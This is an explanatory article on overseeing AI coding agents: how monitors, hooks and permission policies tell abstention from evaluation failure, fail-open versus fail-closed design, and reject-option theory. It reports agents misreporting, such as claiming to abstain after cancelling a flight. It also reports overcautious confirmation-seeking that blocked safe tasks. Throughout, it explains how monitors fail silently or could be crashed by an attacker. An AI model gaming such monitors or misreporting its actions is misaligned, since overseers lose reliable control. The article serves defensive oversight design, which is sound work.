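# Telling abstention from evaluation failure in AI agent oversight

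## What the checks on an AI agent do and what they can report

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing actions, and ordinary software carries those actions out. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool, such as a shell or a database client, and gives the arguments to run it with. Some tool calls do irreversible damage, so developers place checks between the request and the tool. A *check* is any component that examines a proposed action and reports a result. It can be a rule, a classifier, a policy engine, or a second language model that acts as a monitor. Sometimes a check reports neither approval nor objection. It may have examined the action and had nothing to contribute, which is an *abstention*, or it may have crashed, timed out or never started, which is an *evaluation failure*.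 Software that reads the result often cannot distinguish the two.

One example will serve throughout. A developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to clean up old tables in the company's database. The agent looks around and then proposes a shell command that would delete the table `orders_old` from the production database, the one that serves live customers. Three checks examine the request:

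- A path rule denies any command that names a file under the directory `db/production`.
- A language-model monitor reads the conversation together with the command and judges whether the developer asked for this.
- A permission policy lists the operations that the agent may perform on each database.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) rates the harm done in sessions with the company's coding agent on a scale from 0 to 10, and gives deleting rows from a production database as an example of a 7.

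### From the proposal to the enforcement point

The *enforcement point* is the code between the model and the tools that reads the results of the checks and either lets the action run or stops it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, explains this placement on its security blog: by the time a tool call exists, the model has already set the call's arguments, and filters on the model's input and output do not verify whether those arguments are safe to act on. A hook that runs before the call can inspect the arguments and cancel the call.

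Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets users attach such hooks. In an example from its documentation, the model tries to run `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a directory. Claude Code compares the tool's name with the hook's matcher, a pattern that selects shell commands, and then compares the command with a narrower condition that selects only `rm` commands. Both match, so it runs the user's script and passes it the request. The script finds `rm -rf` and prints a denial, and Claude Code cancels the call and shows the model the reason. If the command had been `rm file.txt`, the script would have ended normally and printed nothing. Claude Code would have treated this as no decision and applied its ordinary permission rules, which could still have stopped the call.

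All this assumes that the agent cannot bypass the enforcement point. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes voluntary compliance, in which the agent itself calls the policy engine and can skip the call, from enforced compliance, in which every action must pass through the engine before it executes. *Sapien* (2026) describes an enforced system. A language model writes a policy for each task before work begins, and an enforcer executes a tool call only if the policy allows it. The enforcer reports any denial to the agent, which can try something else without human intervention.

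### Five outcomes

A check can end in five ways.

| Outcome | Did the evaluation complete? | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Yes | The permission policy lists table deletion among the agent's permitted operations on this database |
| Deny | Yes | The permission policy gives the agent read access only |
| Not applicable | Yes | The command names no file, so the path rule has nothing to compare |
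| Undecided | Yes | The monitor reads the whole conversation and cannot establish whether "old tables" included `orders_old` |
| Evaluation failure | No | The monitor's server does not answer within the time limit |

Allow and deny are *verdicts*. "Not applicable" and "undecided" are both abstentions, but they are not equivalent. When the path rule does not apply, the enforcement point gains no information about the deletion. An undecided monitor is a mild warning, because the monitor is meant to cover this action and evaluated it but could not clear it.

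The division has a precedent outside AI. The *Specification for the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format (XCCDF) Version 1.2*, from the US standards institute NIST, defines a format for recording whether a computer meets a security checklist. The format has separate results for "pass", "fail", "notapplicable" and "error". A tool returns "error" when it cannot complete the evaluation, for instance because it lacks the privileges to gather the information. Another result, "unknown", means that the testing tool could not interpret what the checking engine sent back, which is an evaluation failure in the terms used here, although the name sounds like "undecided". The format has no dedicated result for a check that finished but found too little evidence to decide, perhaps because a question about a configuration setting usually has an answer, whereas a question such as whether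 a developer meant to include a particular table may not.

### Hard cases

Suppose the agent saves its delete statement as `db/production/drop.sql` and runs that file. The path rule should deny the command, but its author misspelled the path as `db/prodution`. The rule finds no match and reports "not applicable", which is the right label because the evaluation completed. The error is in what the rule covers, and no result the rule can return will reveal it, because only the author knows what it was meant to cover. Anthropic documents a similar case in which the matcher `mcp__memory`, meant to select every tool on a server called "memory", selects none of them unless the user adds `.*` at the end.

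If the user mistypes the path to a hook's script, the script never starts. This is an evaluation failure, and Claude Code shows an error notice. Anthropic advises users to watch for this notice the first time they run a policy hook. By contrast, a matcher that selects nothing is valid configuration, so Claude Code shows no error.

The monitor that read only half the transcript is harder to classify. Early in the session, the developer wrote "leave anything with orders in its name alone". When the conversation grew long, the agent's software condensed it to save space and dropped that sentence. The monitor reads what remains, finds a request to clean up old tables, and returns "allow". Anthropic's page on permission modes warns that its classifier rereads the user's stated boundaries from the transcript at every check, so a boundary can be lost when condensing removes the message that contained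 it.

A workable test for telling a verdict from an evaluation failure is whether the check received the input its design calls for. That input can be partial. Anthropic deliberately strips tool results from the requests that Claude Code sends to its classifier, so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot manipulate the classifier directly. A decision on that reduced transcript is a completed evaluation. But the design depends on the user's instructions, so an "allow" from a classifier that lost them is an evaluation failure, even though it has the form of a verdict. The classifier cannot report the loss itself, so whichever component shortened the transcript has to report it, or the approval will look like any other. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* lists missing context, along with ambiguous intent, among the reasons the classifier may let a risky action through.

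Finally, an administrator may have switched a check off, for example with Claude Code's `disableAllHooks` setting. Nobody expects a disabled hook to start, so it is better to record the decision to disable it and report no outcome for this action than to report an evaluation failure. NIST's format has the result "notselected" for this case, separate from "error" and from "notchecked", which is for rules that the engine did not evaluate. The classification holds only if the person who disabled the check had the authority to do so. Claude Code's settings hierarchy prevents users and projects from disabling hooks that an administrator installed through managed settings.

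### Why yes or no is too little

Many enforcement points read a result that has fewer than five possible values. In *ToolGuardian* (2026), runtime decisions are either "allow" or "block", with tags showing which policy conditions applied. *Agentao* (2026) defines a function that takes the tool, its arguments, the current state and the active policy, and returns ALLOW, PROMPT or DENY, where PROMPT covers calls that need confirmation. The code that implements such a function can crash without returning any of these values, even though the function as defined always returns one.

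If a check can return only "yes" or "no", "allow" becomes "yes", "deny" becomes "no", and the remaining three outcomes must be mapped to one of the two. When any single "no" stops the action, mapping "not applicable" to "no" would make the path rule block every command that names no file, and the agent could hardly work. So developers map it to "yes" or, equivalently, have the check report only objections and treat the absence of one as permission to continue. A crashed check raises no objections either, so unless an exception or a second field reports the crash, the enforcement point receives the same value for a failure as for an abstention. Recording two different outcomes as one value is a *collapse*. Developers who care about safety can still cause one if they make a reasonable choice about rules that do not apply but do not handle broken checks separately.

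The cost of a collapse shows up in how much "no objection found" is worth as evidence. Let *m* be the share of dangerous actions that a working monitor misses, and *f* the share of actions for which its evaluation fails. If failures strike dangerous and harmless actions alike, a dangerous action draws no objection with probability

*f* + (1 − *f*) × *m*.

In a test with planted dangerous commands, Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of 1,053, which puts *m* at about 0.11. Suppose the monitor never objects to a harmless action. If it always runs, the absence of an objection cuts the odds that an action is dangerous to about a ninth of their previous value. If it fails on one action in ten and the record does not show which, the probability that a dangerous action draws no objection rises to about 0.20, and the odds fall only to a fifth. If it never runs, that probability is 1 and the odds do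 not change, although the log still reads "no objection" for every action. This calculation is generous because it treats failures as equally likely for dangerous and harmless actions, whereas an attacker who can make the monitor crash will do so for the dangerous ones.

The same arithmetic applies to human approvals. In that experiment, 1,053 paid testers, who did not know which behaviour was under study, each met one dangerous command among their permission prompts. They stopped 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At the overall rate, an approval reduces the odds that a command is dangerous to roughly 86% of their earlier value. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing its own product, so the exact figures may not carry over to ordinary work. Even so, a logged approval is weak evidence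 that a command is safe when the person approving it has stopped reading the prompts.

### Failing open and failing closed

When a check fails, the enforcement point must either let the action run, which is called *failing open*, or stop it, which is called *failing closed*. These terms apply only to evaluation failure. If a path rule does not apply and the command runs, the system is working as intended.

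Berkeley's computer security course, CS 161, uses a firewall to illustrate the difference between failing closed and failing open. A firewall must explicitly forward each packet, so when it crashes, no packets get through and it has failed closed. If it failed open, an attacker could get packets through by waiting for a crash or causing one. Claude Code contains both behaviours. When a hook on a tool call crashes or times out, the call normally goes ahead, unless the user has set `onFailure` to "block". When Anthropic's server reviews an action and returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

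The classic argument for failing closed comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). One of its eight design principles is *fail-safe defaults*, under which the system refuses access unless something explicitly grants it. Their text, which Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) reproduces for a security course, credits the idea to E. Glaser in 1965 and states it as "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". The reason is that this makes mistakes easier to notice. An error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse legitimate access, and somebody soon complains, whereas an error in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to allow access that should be refused, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

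The shop's path rule is an exclusion, and its typing error opened a gap that nobody saw. If the developer had instead misspelled the test database's name in the permission policy's list of permitted targets, the policy would have refused the agent's first attempt to work there. Requiring permission also prevents an action from running when its check has crashed, because the action needs an explicit "allow" that the check can't give while it is down.

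In *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, Massacci objects that the principle rests on a tacit assumption that a system's purpose is to use information. A user who is denied further access to a file is no worse off than before, but when software controls physical things, denying a person control can be the dangerous outcome. Massacci's example is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019. By his account, the pilots tried to override the anti-stall software, but it blocked them and flew the aircraft into the ground on faulty sensor data. The objection limits the principle but does not apply to the shop's case, where a refusal leaves an unwanted table in place for another day.

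The term "fail-safe" is ambiguous. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) gives it two meanings and calls them opposing design alternatives. In one, a failing system preserves its secure state. In the other, it prevents damage to resources, life or property, even if security suffers. Shirey says Internet standards documents should not use the term without defining it. That warning is still needed, since OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library uses "Fail-Safe Mode" for a default that continues when a guardrail fails to run, which is failing open.

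## When a classifier should decline to decide

A developer can choose in advance when a classifier abstains, but not when it crashes. If the classifier produces a probability for each possible answer, a short calculation shows when withholding the answer would do less harm than giving it. Engineers call this the *reject option*, where "reject" means that the classifier declines to classify an input, not that anyone has denied the action.

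The calculation comes from work on machines that read cheques. C. K. Chow's *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957; reprinted in Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977) considers a device that reads numerals in magnetic ink. Worn printing and electrical noise make some characters ambiguous, so the device needs the option of declining to identify a character rather than risk misreading it.

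Suppose that a correct answer has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1, and a rejection has a loss of *d*, perhaps because a clerk has to look at the cheque. Let *q* be the probability of the most likely class. If the classifier names that class, it is wrong with probability 1 − *q*, so its expected loss is also 1 − *q*. Rejecting has a lower expected loss when *d* < 1 − *q*, so *Chow's rule* is to reject when the highest class probability is below 1 − *d*.

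If a rejection is a tenth as bad as an error, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. With two classes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a classifier should never reject if a rejection is more than half as bad as an error. Chow also proved that, if the probabilities are right, no other rule produces fewer errors for a given share of rejected inputs. This makes the rule useful even to someone who cannot say how bad a rejection is relative to an error.

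### A gate with three choices

The simple form of the rule treats all errors as equally bad. Chow's 1957 paper also includes a general form, because misreading a four as an asterisk may do less damage than misreading it as a nine. The general form assigns a loss to each combination of true character and decision, and picks the decision with the lowest expected loss.

An enforcement point that can escalate to a person needs this general form. Let *p* be the probability that the proposed action is harmful. Allowing a harmful action costs *C*_m, blocking a harmless one costs *C*_f, and asking a person costs *C*_e. Assume for now that the person always decides correctly. The expected costs are then:

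- allow: *p* × *C*_m
- block: (1 − *p*) × *C*_f
- escalate: *C*_e

Allowing has a lower expected loss than escalating when *p* is below *C*_e/*C*_m, and blocking does when *p* is above 1 − *C*_e/*C*_f. Between the two thresholds, escalating has the lowest expected loss. Setting the loss from either error to 1 and the loss from escalating to *d* gives Chow's rule, with thresholds at *d* and 1 − *d*.

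The shop might measure each outcome in minutes of staff time. Recovering from a wrongly deleted production table takes 1,000 minutes, working around a mistaken block takes 10, and answering a question from the agent takes 2. The thresholds are then 2/1000 = 0.002 and 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

| Probability of harm | Cost of allowing | Cost of blocking | Cost of escalating | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
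| 0.001 | 1 | 9.99 | 2 | Allow |
| 0.01 | 10 | 9.9 | 2 | Escalate |
| 0.3 | 300 | 7 | 2 | Escalate |
| 0.9 | 900 | 1 | 2 | Block |

If the monitor estimates a 30% chance that the developer did not mean `orders_old`, the gate should ask. It should also ask at 1%, although most people would call a 99% chance of harmlessness a clear case. The band between the thresholds is wide because a question takes little time compared with either mistake. The band disappears if a question takes longer than *C*_m × *C*_f/(*C*_m + *C*_f), about 9.9 minutes here. The gate then has a single threshold, at a probability of about 0.01, and blocks anything above it.

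The lower threshold is also harder to trust. A developer who labels 1,000 actions with scores near 0.002 should expect about two to be harmful, but could easily find none or four by chance. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A three-way gate already has two thresholds, so a developer can tune each one on recorded cases instead of relying on the formula.

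### Ambiguity and novelty

A classifier can be unsure for two quite different reasons. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of the field, derive them from the standard decomposition of expected prediction error into three parts:

- *Noise* is variation in the true answer among inputs that look the same to the classifier.
- *Bias* is the systematic gap between the truth and what this type of model can learn.
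- *Variance* is the amount by which the prediction would change if the developer had trained the model on a different sample.

In *ambiguity rejection*, a classifier declines to decide because noise or bias is high. Either the classes overlap near the input, or the model's form doesn't let it separate them there. In *novelty rejection*, the classifier declines because variance is high, which happens when the input is unlike the training data and the model has to extrapolate.

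A monitor should return "undecided" when a request is ambiguous. For example, a developer might ask an agent to clean up old tables, and different people would mean different things by those words. More training would not resolve the ambiguity, because the transcript does not show what this developer meant.

Novelty corresponds to "not applicable" only when the training data marks the limits of what the classifier is supposed to cover. The survey describes a sleep-stage classifier trained only on adults. It was 77.7% accurate on adults and 66.8% on children, so its developers added an outlier detector that rejected most of the children's recordings. If a clinic offers the classifier for adults only, a child's recording is outside its scope, and "not applicable" is the right label.

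A monitor on an AI agent usually has to check more kinds of actions than its training data covers. Suppose a shop adds a payments tool to its agent, but the monitor was trained only on shell commands. The developer still expects it to check payments. If it reports "not applicable", the enforcement point may leave payments to another check. The monitor is responsible for checking the payment but lacks the evidence to judge it, so it should report "undecided" and give novelty as the reason.

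Detecting novel inputs requires a separate measurement of how far each input lies from the training data, because a threshold on the class probabilities does not detect them. A classifier can give an unfamiliar payment a harm probability of 0.0001 simply because nothing in the request resembles the dangerous shell commands in its training set. The three-way gate would then allow the payment.

Hendrickx and colleagues sort designs by where the decision to reject is made. A *separated* rejector filters inputs before they reach the classifier, which suits inputs that are out of scope or novel. A *dependent* rejector uses the classifier's output, as Chow's rule does. An *integrated* rejector treats rejection as one more class, as does a language-model monitor whose instructions permit the answer "unsure". Because classification and rejection can't be separated in an integrated rejector, a developer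 who wants fewer "unsure" answers has no threshold to adjust and must change the prompt or the training.

Two of the survey's examples of novelty should concern anyone who runs a monitor: adversaries who construct misleading inputs, and broken sensors, which can fail in more ways than any training set includes. A monitor that receives an empty transcript is like a classifier with a broken sensor. A good novelty detector would flag the transcript as unfamiliar, and the monitor would abstain. This prevents a false "allow", but by the test in the previous section it is still an evaluation failure. With the novelty detector alone, the log would make the missing input look like a cautious decision by the monitor.

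### Coverage against error

A classifier that rejects more inputs makes fewer errors on the rest. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, call this the risk-coverage trade-off. They call classification with a reject option *selective classification*. A selective classifier consists of two functions. One predicts a class, and the other returns 1 to accept the prediction or 0 to reject it. *Coverage* is the share of inputs the classifier accepts, and *selective risk* is the average loss on those inputs.

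Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), in the same collection, includes an example of how many correct answers a classifier can lose by rejecting uncertain inputs. Two classes are equally common. Measurements of class A are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and measurements of class B are spread evenly between 0.5 and 2.5. The classes overlap between 0.5 and 1, where A is twice as likely as B. This overlap contains three eighths of all inputs. A classifier that answers "A" throughout the overlap is wrong on a third of those inputs, or one eighth of the total. A classifier that rejects the whole overlap makes no errors, but its coverage falls to five eighths, and it would have classified two thirds of the rejected inputs correctly by answering "A".

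As the error rate falls, avoiding each further error takes more rejections. Under Chow's rule, when the developer lowers *d* slightly, the newly rejected inputs have an error probability of almost exactly *d*. Rejecting 100 more inputs therefore avoids about 30 errors when *d* is 0.3, but only about one when *d* is 0.01. If the classifier is a gate on an agent, each extra rejection means another question for a person.

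The same fact lets an operator estimate errors from logged decisions without labels. The operator lowers *d* step by step, counts the newly rejected inputs at each step, multiplies each count by the current *d*, and adds up the results. Chow recommended the method because rejections are easy to spot, whereas spotting an error requires someone to inspect the input. However, the method depends on the classifier's own probabilities being accurate. In a 1972 paper also included in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, Fukunaga and Kessell found that it underestimated the true error when a classifier's designers had estimated the underlying distributions from samples.

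Raw error rates can also mislead when harm is rare. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a gate that allows everything has full coverage and an error rate of only 0.1%. Weighting errors by the damage they do makes the problem visible. If each harmful action loses 1,000 minutes, the same gate loses an average of one minute per action. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) defines selective risk this way, as the expected loss on accepted predictions. It also describes an alternative to assigning a loss to each rejection, in which the developer sets a ceiling on selective risk and looks for the classifier with the highest coverage below that ceiling. This suits an organisation that can say how much damage it will tolerate but not what a minute of a reviewer's attention is worth.

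### When the person can also be wrong

The calculation for the three-way gate assumed a reviewer who never errs. Research on *learning to defer* drops that assumption. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel replace the fixed penalty for a rejection with the loss from the person's decision, so the classifier learns to hand over the cases that this particular person handles better. They found that such systems could be more accurate and less biased than ones trained with a fixed penalty, even when the person was biased or inconsistent.

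When all errors are equally bad, the ideal rule is for a classifier to defer to a person if the person's probability of being right about the input is higher than the classifier's highest class probability. A classifier that is only 60% sure should therefore still answer if the person has no more than a 50% chance of being right. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag designed a training loss that leads a model to this rule as its training data grows.

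Suppose the shop's reviewer stops a share *s* of the harmful actions they review and never blocks a harmless one. The cost of escalating is then *C*_e + *p* × (1 − *s*) × *C*_m, because some harmful actions get through review. With the same three costs as before and a reviewer who stops 90% of harmful actions, escalation has the lowest cost only when *p* is between about 0.0022 and 0.073. With a perfect reviewer, the upper threshold was 0.8. Above 0.073, the shop's gate should block without asking, because the one-in-ten chance that the reviewer lets a disaster through outweighs the ten minutes lost to a mistaken block.

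If the reviewer stops fewer than about 20% of harmful actions, escalation is not the cheapest choice at any probability of harm. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped a smaller share than that, even early in a session. With such reviewers, the shop would do better to stop escalating and block every action with a probability of harm above 0.01.

That conclusion is probably too strong for a well-designed escalation. Those testers saw the dangerous command among many routine prompts, whereas a gate that prompts only in doubtful cases would interrupt people less often and might get more of their attention. The developer at the shop also knows which tables "old tables" meant, which no classifier can read off the transcript. A question such as "Did you mean to include `orders_old`?" draws on that knowledge, but a bare request to approve a shell command may not.

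### How well language models abstain

The theory so far concerns classifiers that output probabilities, but many monitors are language models that answer in words. An integrated "unsure" answer is useful only if the model gives it when it should. Most of the evidence on whether models do this comes from models that answer questions or carry out tasks, and very little comes from models that check another model's actions.

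*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and some omit a necessary fact. One example asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. For mathematics and science, the researchers deleted the context before the final question in solvable problems. Another language model judged whether each response abstained, and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

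The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset of known unknowns to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. Training models to reason at length before answering reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. These reasoning models often expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but do not abstain openly.

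These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The mismatch between reasoning and final answer still matters for monitor design. If a monitor can express doubt in its reasoning but leave it out of its final answer, a developer who reads only the answer will count some undecided cases as verdicts. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written system prompt increased abstention. This is easy to try, though they doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

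The problem is harder for an agent, because it may discover a reason to stop only after it has begun. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ by one change to the instruction, the tools or the environment, so that the agent should act in one and refuse or ask in the other. In one pair, the agent must confirm that a policy document is the approved version before summarising it. In the version where it should abstain, the file's metadata gives the year as 2024 but the official registry gives it as 2025.

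An agent passes a pair only if it handles both the "act" and the "abstain" version correctly. Always acting or always refusing scores zero, and acting at random has an expected score of at most 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, the models got 80.6% of the "act" versions right and 59.1% of the "abstain" versions. Within a model, success on one version of a pair was only weakly correlated with success on the other (about −0.10). The scores date from the first half of 2026, and the newest models tested already have successors.

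The breakdown of the "abstain" runs is more useful here than the ranking.

| Did the agent take the critical action or deliver the unjustified result? | Did it say that it was abstaining? | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 59.9% |
| No | No | 17.8% |
| Yes | No | 19.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 2.6% |

In the 17.8% of runs with neither action nor refusal, the agent did no harm but gave the user no usable signal. Someone who looks only at the unfinished task cannot tell such a run from a crash. In the 2.6%, agents claimed to have held back when they had not. Several, for example, cancelled a flight before they noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. An agent's own statement is therefore poor evidence that it abstained, and Liu and colleagues also inspected the tool calls.

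When the reason to stop emerged during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool result had already shown it. The agents also refused about as often when an action would change the environment (63.0%) as when they only had to report information (62.0%). The shop's developer therefore cannot count on the agent to become more careful when its next command deletes something. This is a reason to put the costs into the gate, where *C*_m can be as large as the damage warrants.

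Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, come closest to testing a gate. They wrote 144 simulated scenarios in personnel administration and server operations. In 120 of them, the agent lacks a required input, a confirmed state or the user's authorisation, and should stop; in the other 24, it has everything it needs and should proceed. They ran seven models under three conditions: with no policy on abstaining, with a policy in the system prompt, and with a checkpoint that inspects each tool call before it runs. The checkpoint looks for missing fields, verifies the state of the system, and uses a separate model, GPT-4o, to judge whether the user has authorised the action.

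The table shows the share of hazardous scenarios that ended in a block or a warning, and then the share of safe scenarios the agent completed.

| Model | No policy | Policy in the prompt | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 79.2% | 83.3% / 4.2% | 90.0% / 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 29.2% | 75.8% / 8.3% | 90.0% / 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 45.8% | 81.7% / 62.5% | 90.8% / 91.7% |
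| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% / 91.7% | 63.3% / 83.3% | 87.5% / 75.0% |

With the policy in its prompt, GPT-4o stopped more hazardous actions but completed only one of the 24 safe scenarios, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The checkpoint produced the highest blocking rate for all seven models. Part of its usability advantage may come from an extra instruction in that condition's system prompt, which told the model to proceed without asking again once the user had confirmed. The prompt-only condition lacked this instruction, and a fair comparison would include it in both. Small differences between models also mean little, because there are few safe scenarios and most of the 144 scenarios are a model's paraphrases of 24 originals.

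Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the remaining 9% to 12.5% of hazardous scenarios to agents that declined on their own before calling any tool. The checkpoint had nothing to inspect, so it left no record. An observer would see the same thing if the agent had crashed, so Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue for a structured record of every pause.

*Designing for Doubt* partly tests a monitor, because its checkpoint includes a separate model, a GPT-4o guard. Its results cover the agent, prompt and checkpoint together, so they do not show how often the guard was wrong or should have been unsure. *AbstentionBench* and *AGENTABSTAIN* test only the model that answers or acts. Abstaining may be easier for a monitor, which has a narrower question to answer and no task of its own to finish. But if the monitor is the same kind of model with the same training, it may have the same habit of answering.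 Anyone who deploys a monitor with an "unsure" option would need to test that option directly, for instance on transcripts with the deciding sentence removed.

### What the rules need as input

Chow's rule needs the highest class probability. The three-way gate needs *p*, and learning to defer also needs an estimate of how well the person will do. A novelty detector needs the input itself, to measure how unusual that input is. Each of these rules bases its decision on a score. When the monitor's server times out, there is no score, so the theory gives no basis for rejection or any other decision.

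Software will often supply a harm score even when the monitor hasn't produced one. If a program initialises the score to 0 and the call to the monitor fails, the three-way gate compares 0 with the threshold of 0.002 and allows the action. If the initial value is 0.5, the gate escalates, and if it is 1, the gate blocks. The programmer's choice of default determines the decision in each case, but the log records it as the output of a cost calculation.

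Failures also distort the measurements that developers use to tune a classifier. Suppose a monitor should check 1,000 actions. The evaluation fails on 100 of them, and of the 900 that complete, 810 end in a verdict. Coverage is 810/900, or 90%. If the failures are logged as abstentions, coverage appears to be 81%, and a developer may loosen the thresholds of a classifier that was working as intended. If they are logged as "allow", coverage appears to be 91%, which slightly overstates how often the monitor reaches a verdict.

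A developer could extend the three-way gate to cover failures by replacing *p* with the probability that an action is harmful given that its evaluation failed. The classifier cannot estimate this probability because it produced no output. The probability depends on what made the evaluation fail, and above all on whether harmful actions are more likely to cause a failure than harmless ones.

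## Why a language-model monitor may return no verdict

The path rule compares two pieces of text on the machine where the agent runs, while the shop's language-model monitor usually runs on another company's servers. Every check by the monitor is therefore a network request to a service with its own limits and safety filters, and the shop's software has to interpret the text that comes back. A fault at any of these stages can leave the enforcement point without a verdict.

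### One call, from transcript to verdict

When the agent proposes to delete `orders_old`, the shop's software puts the conversation, the command and the monitor's instructions into one request and sends it to the provider. The table lists what can go wrong from there, roughly in the order it would happen. The status codes come from HTTP, the protocol that carries the request, and 200 means success. A *stop reason* is a label in a successful response that shows why the model stopped writing. The labels here come from Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, and other providers have their own.

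| Failure | What comes back | How the caller can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Too many requests, or a server error | Status 429 or 500 | The client software raises an exception |
| Input too long or of an unsupported type | A status in the 400s | The client software raises an exception |
| No reply in time | Nothing | The caller's own time limit expires |
| The provider's filter blocks the request | Status 200, no text | Stop reason "refusal" |
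| The monitor declines to discuss the content | Status 200, sometimes with text | Stop reason "refusal", or only the wording |
| The answer is cut short | Status 200, partial text | Stop reason "max_tokens" or "model_context_window_exceeded" |
| The answer is empty | Status 200, no text | Stop reason "end_turn", the same as for a normal answer |
| The answer is unreadable | Status 200, text | Stop reason "end_turn"; the fault appears only in parsing |

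A program that only handles exceptions will notice the failures in the first three rows and treat all the others as successful calls. Even the failures it notices can have mundane causes that nobody planned for. In *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), two test runs stopped midway because the account had run out of credit.

The provider's filter matters more for a monitor than for most software. Several current Claude models have safety classifiers that can decline a request, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that harmless security work can trigger the cyber-harm category. A monitor has to read the commands that look most like attacks. Another category covers prompts that ask the model to reproduce its internal reasoning, for instance in a JSON field called "reasoning". Monitor prompts often include a similar request because developers want the model to think before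 it decides. A developer who moves an old prompt to a newer model may therefore get refusals whatever the agent did. Anthropic advises changing the prompt, since a request for a short explanation is still acceptable.

The reason attached to a refusal is only a rough guide to its cause. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, a block by a classifier and a refusal by the model itself both appear as "refusal". A separate category field identifies the classifier, but it can be empty. If a caller asks Anthropic's service to retry a refused request on a second model and that model is overloaded, the service returns the original refusal. According to AI SDK's *Object generation failed with OpenAI*, a developer using OpenAI's models may see the reason "content-filter" when the real fault is an incompatible data type in the requested answer format.

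Providers also use different names for the same event. Bellibatlu and colleagues list "refusal" for Anthropic, "content_filter" for services that follow OpenAI's conventions, and "SAFETY" or "RECITATION" for Google. Software that recognises only one of these names will record no refusals from the other providers' models.

An answer that is cut off may be mistaken for a verdict. If the monitor reaches its length limit after writing "The developer asked for old tables to go, so this looks fine, except that", a parser that searches for "fine" will record an approval. Models that reason before answering can also reach the limit while still reasoning and return no answer. If a refusal interrupts an answer, Anthropic tells callers to discard the partial text.

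A model can return an empty answer with the stop reason for normal completion. Anthropic's sample code for handling responses returns an empty string in that case. This is harmless in a chatbot, but an enforcement point that searches the string for an objection will not find one.

A response can arrive in full and still contain no usable verdict. *ThinkGuard* (2025) describes this problem in *guard models*, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard 2 sometimes gave conflicting output with the same label repeated several times, and Aegis Guard added unrelated political content. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) examined models that graded code comments and found broken JSON, endless repetition that ran into the length limit, and refusals that did not fit the expected structure. Some answers were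 valid JSON with empty fields, which a syntax check would accept.

### How often the answer is missing, and how researchers count it

Most published rates of missing verdicts come from *judges*, language models that score other models' output in research. A judge does much the same work as a monitor, but it scores recorded text and no tool call is waiting for its verdict, so its rates are a rough guide to how often a monitor might return none. The rates are hard to compare across studies because some researchers drop missing verdicts, some count them as errors and some count them as safe results.

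*JudgeSense* has the most detailed counts. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judges 880 items, each in two wordings, and recorded every call as a verdict, a refusal flagged by the provider, or malformed output that their parser could not read. For most combinations of judge and task, the rates of refusal and malformed output were both close to zero. When judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, no judge's malformed rate exceeded 0.8%. But on other tasks, two of these judges had much higher rates. Qwen3.8 27B gave malformed answers to 11.4% of yes-or-no questions about facts, and Gemma 4 31B did so for 9.2% of items asking which of two medical passages was more relevant to a query.

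In the most extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed answers over 1,000 calls on those medical passages. Claude Haiku 4.5 received the same prompts and refused none.

Bellibatlu and colleagues excluded refusals when they calculated how often the judge gave malformed answers. Of the 751 calls the judge attempted, 168 (22.4%) produced malformed answers. Counting refusals as malformed would have raised the rate to 41.7%, and a developer would then try to fix the format, although more than half of the failures had nothing to do with it. The malformed rate also depended heavily on the prompt. It was 32.7% under one wording and 12.2% under the other, and some of the prompts did not insist on a one-letter answer.

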